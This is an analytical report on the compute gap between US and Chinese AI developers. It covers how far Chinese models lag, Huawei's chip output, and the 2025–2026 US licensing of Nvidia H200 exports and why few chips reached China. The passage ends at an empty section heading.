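Each of the model's parameters, or weights, takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that weight. Developers can use extra compute to train a bigger model, train on more text, or both, and models have improved fairly predictably as compute has increased. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

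Experiments take even more compute than the final training run. Researchers first test designs and data on smaller models, and after that run they improve the model through further training, called post-training. Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so it takes longer to learn which ones work.

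Compute also limits how many people can use a model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand exceeded its compute, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that turns customers away loses revenue it could spend on more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Users also provide feedback, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, thinks US companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on it.

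### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute

Training compute grows so fast that even a large gap amounts to a fairly short delay. Suppose a Chinese company always trains with a tenth as much compute as its US rival. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the Chinese company will reach the rival's current level in about 18 months.

Better methods shorten the delay. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold every year. If both companies use the same methods, the delay is:

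lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(4.5 × 3)

| US compute advantage | Lag if only training compute grows | Lag if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 20 times | 24 months | 14 months |
| 25 times | 26 months | 15 months |

On these assumptions, each doubling of the US advantage adds only about three months to China's lag. The formula is crude because it ignores differences in data and skill. The lags would also be longer if progress slowed, and training compute probably can't keep growing 4.5-fold a year, since the computing power of new chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

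The measured gaps are shorter than any lag in the table. Either Chinese developers have other ways to make up for scarce compute, or the tests understate the gap, and probably both are true.

Once a US company shows that an approach works, Chinese developers can go straight to it without repeating the failed experiments that came before. They also often publish their own methods for each other to use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards saving compute, for example by compressing models or making inference more efficient. The timing is consistent with scarcity making people economise, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift.

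Mixture-of-experts models save a great deal of compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on. Tech Buzz China assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken about 27 times as many operations. US companies use this design too, so it better explains how Moonshot could train such a large model than how it kept up with them.

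Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they send a stronger US model many questions and tasks and train their own model to give similar answers. The answers can replace some of the reinforcement learning their model might otherwise need, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for the successful ones. Distillation is far more useful for catching up than for overtaking, and it stops working if US companies don't give outsiders access to their best models.

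There is no good public estimate of how much Chinese models owe to distillation, but it is unlikely to fully explain their performance. Lambert's article on Kimi K3 for Interconnects gives much of the credit to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and architecture, and describes the company as competing against OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources.

Some recent Chinese gains came without a new base model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. KrASIA reports that both versions have the same base model, so the improvement came from post-training. Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

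Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, but most of it goes into generating attempts, which is inference. Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's at inference than at training large models. If progress keeps shifting towards post-training, weaker chips will hurt Chinese developers less.

The last reason is that developing one good model takes only a small part of a country's compute. A project on the scale of Kimi K3, including experiments, would occupy about 25,000 H100e for eight months, based on Tech Buzz China's figures. That is about 1% of the 2.8 million H100e that Zakaria estimates Chinese companies have. China could therefore keep a few developers near the frontier by giving them most of its scarce chips, though it would still have much less compute than the US for serving users.

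So far, China has spread its chips across many developers. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that dozens were sharing the domestic supply, which left none of them enough for the largest training runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks China has too many companies building large models and expects the number to fall, according to iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

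Most measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Chinese companies also have closed models, which these comparisons leave out.

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude model scored 368.

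The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over time. On its own index of general ability, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3's score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, and that some of the scores rest on only a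 few tests.

The cybersecurity gap may be wider because US models' hacking ability improved sharply in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called that month's advances among the largest it had seen. In the summer, it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry's figure also predates the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights, but Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write attacks before publishing the weights.

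Results also vary by skill. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat the leading US models of the time at finding known software flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The true gap is probably larger than these figures, because they count only models that the public can use. If a US company finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a measured gap of three months is really six. Axios reports that some US companies are slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese companies keep releasing theirs, so the measured gap shrinks even if the real one doesn't. Chinese companies delay too, but apparently less. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it published the weights.

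Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison, estimated their lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. Lambert finds closed models more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores.

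### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers describe compute as their main problem. The most detailed account is the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, which spread in July 2026 but dates the meeting to 20 May. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software produced the text from a recording, that some numbers may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. But *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek paused a funding round after the leak, which suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine.

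In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Chinese researchers are less experienced mainly because they have had less compute for experiments. DeepSeek still expects larger models to be better but hasn't had enough compute to find where the gains stop. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has only enough compute for models with tens of billions of parameters. Liang presumably meant the parameters active for each token, because DeepSeek's models are far larger in total.

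iFeng's summary has Liang putting China 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives the range as six to 18 months. The formula above gives 14 months for a twentyfold gap, so Liang's estimate is at least consistent with the growth rates. It is well above the gaps on public tests, perhaps because Liang was allowing for unreleased US models. Liang was also raising money at the time, and had a reason to emphasise a problem that money might solve.

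Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai (known in Chinese as Zhipu), was gloomier at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," he said, according to GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push* (2026).

Models released since then don't support Tang's claim. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows the lag of open-weight models falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to somewhere from two to three and a half months in mid-2026. Z.ai's own models were among those that narrowed the gap. Lambert found it surprising that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. Tang could still be right about models that US companies haven't released.

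Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to the Nvidia chips it uses overseas, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). A model falls further behind until its successor arrives, so six more months between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag and six months to its maximum. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro could offset some of this added lag.

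### Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Until recently, nearly all Chinese developers trained on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 language models that Chinese developers released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

Running AI models for users on Chinese chips is now realistic. Tech Buzz China estimates that DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash model, or three to five trillion if all went to the larger V4 Pro. It estimates demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at three to ten trillion tokens a day, so the chips could handle most or all of it, though the free chatbot would need more. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Ascend 950s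 were already handling substantial live traffic.

The evidence on training is weaker. Ascend chips reportedly did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but possibly only the post-training. Tech Buzz China found that the 16,000 chips could do much of the post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

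Meituan's claimed run on 50,000 Chinese chips included pre-training, and the reported figures are plausible. The model, LongCat 2.0, uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, so the formula for training compute gives about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan probably used chips like the Ascend 910B, which performs 376 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Huawei has reported reaching 30% of its chips' peak speed in one of its own training runs. At that rate, 50,000 chips would finish in about three weeks without interruptions. Tech Buzz China estimates 33 days, which allows for failures and restarts.

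LongCat is not a frontier model, however. Tech Buzz China places it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. Kimi K3 took more than twice as much compute, and frontier runs keep growing. Tech Buzz China estimates 49 days for K3 on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. At that rate, a run 4.5 times as large would take more than seven months.

The 160,000-chip cluster that DeepSeek plans could finish the larger run in about ten weeks if it worked as efficiently. With experiments and post-training included, the project could occupy the cluster for nearly a year. The cluster would use half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving fewer for other Chinese developers. According to iFeng, Liang thinks that the bottleneck is how many chips China can make and that software for them is no longer the problem.

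## What has export control relief amounted to so far?

Relief has added very little to China's computing power so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. If most of those were H200s, they would roughly match Huawei's entire 2026 output. But Nvidia's revenue suggests the company sold fewer than 100,000 of them before it stopped shipping in November. The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which let in only small batches.

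### The H20 and the B30A in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. The government reversed its position in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government still hadn't published a regulation to put the agreement into effect, according to Fortune (2025).

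Kress thought Nvidia might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 H20s, while Zakaria counts 1.5 million sold to China in all. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected no improvement the next quarter. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying the H20.

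Nvidia also wanted to sell China a weaker version of its Blackwell chips, the B30A. It would have had one logic die instead of the B300's two, making it about half as fast. After meeting President Xi in South Korea in October 2025, President Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Soon afterwards, the administration refused to allow the B30A's sale to China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the ban on exporting Blackwell chips directly to China still stood in July 2026.

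### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In a social media post quoted by ArcaMax, he promised that 25% would go to the United States. The announcement followed trade negotiations with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It is fast enough to be good for training, and its TPP is more than three times the licensing threshold of 4,800.

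### How the January 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS refused licences by default. It now considers each application on its merits, and can still refuse.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second:

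| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 27,000 | about 4 TB/s | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8 TB/s | No |

The B30A's figures are based on the assumption that it would have been exactly half a B300. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, one of the rule's two example chips. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, the new rule also limits memory bandwidth, but the limit is generous, at nearly twice the H100's.

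**The 50% cap.** The rule also limits how much of each product can go to China:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers

Both totals cover a single product and run from its launch to the date of the application. For equally fast chips, this is the same as counting chips. If US customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to half a million. The cap stops growing once US customers switch to newer chips.

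The cap also makes it pointless to design another chip just for China, like Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20, because a chip that nobody buys in the United States has a cap of zero. And the rule covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so the H20 doesn't qualify, even though it is far weaker than the H200.

To protect US supply, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that foundries won't make the exported chips with capacity they would otherwise use for similar or better chips for US users.

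Nvidia would probably struggle to promise this for newly made chips. TSMC makes the H200 on the same class of process as Blackwell, and according to VectorShift, Nvidia's managers said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity and that memory and foundry capacity were short. The promise is easier to keep for chips already in stock. The rule also allows for "normal lead times", so a US customer who already faces a long wait might not count as delayed.

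**Customers.** The exporter must certify that the chips aren't for military or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist, is involved. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The buyer needs BIS's permission to share the weights of models trained on the chips with users who aren't on the exporter's list. BIS says it will routinely check what exporters certify, but checking who uses a chip inside a Chinese data centre would be difficult.

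Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' speed, memory and interconnects. It can test a sample, but it must do so in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to cross the Pacific twice. Shipments to China from any country other than the United States still face a presumption of denial.

This detour lets the government collect its 25%. The rule doesn't mention a payment. The government charges a separate 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is probably easier to defend in court than the 15% share of H20 revenue would have been.

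### From approval to delivery

| Stage | Number of chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | 3.4 million | Published November 2026 |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Reported November 2026 |
| Chinese officials might let in | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | Reported July 2026 |
| Reached major companies on the mainland | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | August to November 2026 |

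The first two figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast, a Republican, opposes the sales and had already sponsored a bill to restrict them, but the figures come from licence records and agree with other reports. By May, BIS had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Each could buy up to about 100,000, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), for a total of about a million chips.

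The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on that list. BIS didn't necessarily break its own rule by approving them, because the rule uses the Commerce Department's definition of a military user rather than the Pentagon's list. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to sell chips through companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

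EconoTimes (2026), in an article on the licence records, reports that they list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", and Quaggin quotes him calling the quantity "trivial".

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. By November, several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

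### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the rest of their H200s to Hong Kong, one of the few places that would satisfy both governments. The Chinese government wants most of the chips kept off the mainland, and Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs area. The January rule covers only users in China or Macau, but US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If Nvidia wanted to send the chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, BIS would still presume that it should deny a licence.

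However, Hong Kong is a poor place to use them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that the city can't supply enough electricity. Each H200 can draw 700 watts, so 600,000 would need 420 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That is about one and a half times the combined capacity of the four AI buildings at Horinger.

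The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At a roughly estimated price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. Selling 600,000 would have brought in $15 billion to $18 billion. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain the difference, because Kessler was still calling exports trivial in mid-July. Either the sources overstated the number, or Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the chips in Hong Kong.

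The revenue is probably the better guide to what Chinese companies have bought. Even if all those chips were running, they would add less than 100,000 H100e, about 3% of the 2.8 million H100e that Zakaria estimates Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

The sales also mattered little to Nvidia, making up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. In August, it had left Chinese sales of data-centre computing products out of its forecast.

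### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne reports that Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

Politics may have played a part. Huang had resigned the week before, and on the day of Kress's statement Nvidia announced a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). The explanation may also be commercial, since Nvidia has little reason to send more H200s if hundreds of thousands are already waiting in Hong Kong.

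Political pressure has increased since then. Mast published the licence records two days after Kress's statement. Huang has since returned as chief executive, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was just as critical of the sales. As of early December, the January rule was still in force, but Nvidia had announced no plan to resume shipping.

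### Why does the Chinese government limit imports?

Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server. Huawei was quoting about a third of that for its Ascend 950DT in September, though the 950DT has half the H200's TPP. Servers with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

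The Chinese government may be keeping H200s off the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, which is the reason the Financial Times gave. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they might get limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This division makes sense because Chinese chips are much closer to Nvidia's at inference than at training.

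Huawei hardly needs protection now, since it can't make enough chips to meet demand. It would probably lose few sales this year if China let in 600,000 H200s. But companies that build their systems around Nvidia's software might not switch to Huawei when it has more chips to sell. The Chinese government also has good reason to worry about relying on American chips, since the US halted H20 sales in April 2025.

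The other explanation is that the Chinese government is bargaining. By showing that it can do without the H200, it might hope to get something better, such as Blackwell chips or the HBM it asked for in the 2025 trade talks. The stockpile in Hong Kong would make this strategy less risky, because officials could quickly let the chips in if they changed their minds.

The US government has treated export controls as negotiable. In June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with China. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the department hadn't added a single Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned the controls into "a bargaining chip", according to AsiaOne.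 Keeping CXMT off the list may matter more to China than the H200s, because Huawei's future output depends heavily on Chinese HBM.

The evidence for protection is stronger. Several news reports attribute that motive to Chinese officials, while the case for bargaining rests mostly on what China might gain. Chinese officials also discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and have kept most H200s out through nearly a year of negotiations. Both motives could be at work, but bargaining would probably lead China to accept large numbers of Blackwell chips if the US government offered them, while protecting its own industry would lead it to limit those too.

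A large order for Nvidia cards may provide an earlier test. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow in China. At list prices the order is worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. Cards like these suit inference better than training large models. If Chinese officials let in the whole order, it would be hard to argue that they are reserving inference for Chinese chips.

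## How far would chip sales to China narrow the gap?

The H200 sales so far have left China's share of the world's AI compute at about 6%. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip that US officials approved, the share would be about 8%, and 3 million H200s would bring it to 13%. Making new chips for China would also use memory and factory capacity that US customers need, and could reduce those customers' compute by more than China gained. The gap would narrow much more if the US let China buy a newer chip each time Nvidia launched a new generation.

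### Three volumes of H200s

The table starts from the earlier estimate that 2.7 million of the world's 44 million H100e will be inside China at the end of 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100e.

| H200s sold to China | Value | Compute in China (H100e) | China's share | Rest of the world's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.7 million | 6.1% | 15 times |
| 90,000 (about what Nvidia has sold) | $2.4 billion | 2.8 million | 6.3% | 15 times |
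| 880,000 (the number approved) | $24 billion | 3.6 million | 8.1% | 11 times |
| 3 million | $81 billion | 5.7 million | 13% | 7 times |

The values assume a price of $27,000 a chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives that price for Chinese orders. The example also assumes that each chip sold to China means one fewer for other buyers, so the world total stays at 44 million. If the chips were all added to the world total instead, 3 million would give China 12%.

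Applied to these shares, the rough formula given earlier for the lag between AI models implies that the approved chips would shorten China's lag by about six weeks, and 3 million chips would shorten it by about four months. The 90,000 chips shorten it by less than a week.

The effect could be larger if a few developers got most of the chips. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A project like Kimi K3 needs about 25,000 H100e for eight months, so Alibaba could run three such projects at once on its approved chips alone. Tencent's approved chips would provide nearly twice the compute at Horinger.

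### What forecasters expected

The figure of 3 million comes from McGuire, who assumed in December 2025 that Nvidia would sell China that many H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later figures support this comparison. They imply that Huawei will make only about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM, so it might not reach 3 million a year until 2029 or 2030.

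McGuire also imagined four Chinese companies each putting 750,000 H200s into a single data centre. Each site would have been nearly three times as powerful as the world's largest at the time, but would now have about two-thirds of the compute at Colossus 2, which shows how quickly a fixed number of chips loses importance.

The January rule came out after McGuire's forecast and made 3 million impossible, because it limits China to half of what US customers have received. CNAS (2026) estimated the limit by assuming that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to US customers:

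2 million × 85% × 50% = 850,000 chips

IFP assumed a US share of 75% and calculated a limit of about 790,000 chips. After allowing for AMD's chips and for errors in the sales data, it put the limit for both companies at 817,000 to one million. BIS had therefore approved about as many chips by May as the rule seems to allow.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, predicted that the limit would rise by 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off. That would require US customers to buy about 300,000 more H200s or similar AMD chips each quarter. IFP reports that combined worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had already fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so the limit has probably grown very little.

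Forecasters disagreed more about how these sales would compare with China's own production. IFP said a million chips would provide about four times as much compute as China could make in 2026. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The researcher Erich Grunewald expected China to acquire a total of 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 1.1 million H100e. He expected H200s to provide about 60% of that compute and Huawei's chips about 25%, with smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad providing the rest.

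| Forecast for 2026 | Sales to China (H100e) | Chinese output (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 1 million | 250,000 (implied) | 4 |
| McGuire, high case for Huawei | 3 million | 1.3 million | 2.4 |
| Grunewald | 660,000 | 270,000 | 2.4 |
| CNAS | 900,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| Approved chips, with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei | 880,000 | 880,000 | 1 |

### Why the approved chips equal Huawei's whole output

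By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 average only 0.59 H100-equivalents each. One H200 therefore has the computing power of about 1.7 Ascends, and the approved chips match the computing power of a year of Huawei's production.

The comparison is similar for memory. If the approved chips were all H200s, they would have about 10% more total memory bandwidth than the year's Ascends. They would also be considerably more useful for training, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill, and because Nvidia's software is more reliable.

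IFP's ratio is higher mainly because IFP assumed much lower Chinese output. IFP doesn't show its working, but dividing a million chips by four implies Chinese output of about 250,000 H100e. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate for Huawei that works out at a similar figure, about 235,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis expected an HBM shortage to reduce Huawei's output in 2026.

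Epoch AI's total includes 380,000 H100e of chips with slower memory and another 380,000 with foreign HBM. If "domestic" production excludes the chips with foreign HBM, Huawei's output is 500,000 H100e, and a million H200s would provide twice as much computing power. If it includes only chips with Chinese HBM, the H200s would provide about eight times as much. IFP's figure is within this range, but it is a poor guide to how much the sales would add to the computing power China is actually getting.

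### How the forecasts turned out

In August, when deliveries had only just begun, Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported that H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

The chips Nvidia sold before it stopped shipping in November provided about 9% of the compute that China gained from H200s and Ascends in 2026, or less if smuggled chips are included. Grunewald's total was still about right, because Nvidia sold far fewer chips than he expected but Huawei made about three times as many as he expected.

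The forecasters were right that Chinese companies wanted the chips. By January, these companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, far more than Nvidia had in stock. But nearly a year after Trump's announcement, most H200s still can't enter the mainland. McGuire had thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP had expected Chinese limits on imports to be short-lived or to shrink.

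The forecasts still help us judge what would happen if the Chinese government changed its mind. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them in would raise China's share of the world's compute to about 7.5% as soon as companies could install them.

### What if China could buy Blackwells?

IFP's October 2025 report considered much larger sales of the B30A, the half-speed Blackwell that the administration later refused to allow. It compared how much of the compute made in 2026 each country would get:

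US advantage = 75% × (US output − chips sent to China) ÷ (Chinese output + chips sent to China)

"US output" means chips designed by American companies, wherever TSMC or others make them. The 75% is the share of the remaining chips that IFP expected to stay in the United States. IFP assumed US output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or 26 million H100e, and Chinese output of 167,000 B300-equivalents, or about 630,000 H100e. If manufacturers could make extra chips to meet Chinese demand, sales to China would not reduce the supply for other buyers, so the first bracket would contain only US output.

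| China obtains | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No US chips | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% of US output, by smuggling | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45% of all US designers' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

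The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The higher percentages apply if Chinese companies stockpile chips, as they did with chipmaking equipment in 2024.

Even the 26% scenario involves very large sales of about 2.3 million B30As, or 4.3 million H100e, nearly five times what BIS has approved in H200s. In the worked example above, that would bring China's share of the world's compute to about 16%. IFP's ratios look more dramatic because they count only one year's chips, and China starts that year with very few.

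The 31-fold lead was too high even without smuggling, since Huawei alone is making more than IFP assumed for all Chinese companies. Putting Epoch AI's 880,000 H100 equivalents into the formula reduces the lead to 22-fold. In the 26% scenario, the same change reduces the lead only from 4.0 to 3.8, because imported chips would greatly outnumber Chinese ones.

IFP repeated the exercise for Hopper chips in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Without sales or smuggling, it expected a US lead of 21 to 49 times. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to 1.2 to 6.7 times, nearly as much as selling B30As would.

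Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and a cluster of B30As about 20% more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that how many chips China can buy matters far more than which ones.

This argument is strongest when developers work at 8 bits. The B300 can also calculate at 4 bits, about three times as fast as at 8, but the H200 can't. IFP estimated that a dollar spent on H200s buys 70% as much training compute as a dollar spent on B300s if both run at 8 bits, but only 20% if the B300s run at 4. The H200 will therefore become less competitive as US developers learn to train at 4 bits.

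### When chips for China replace chips for US customers

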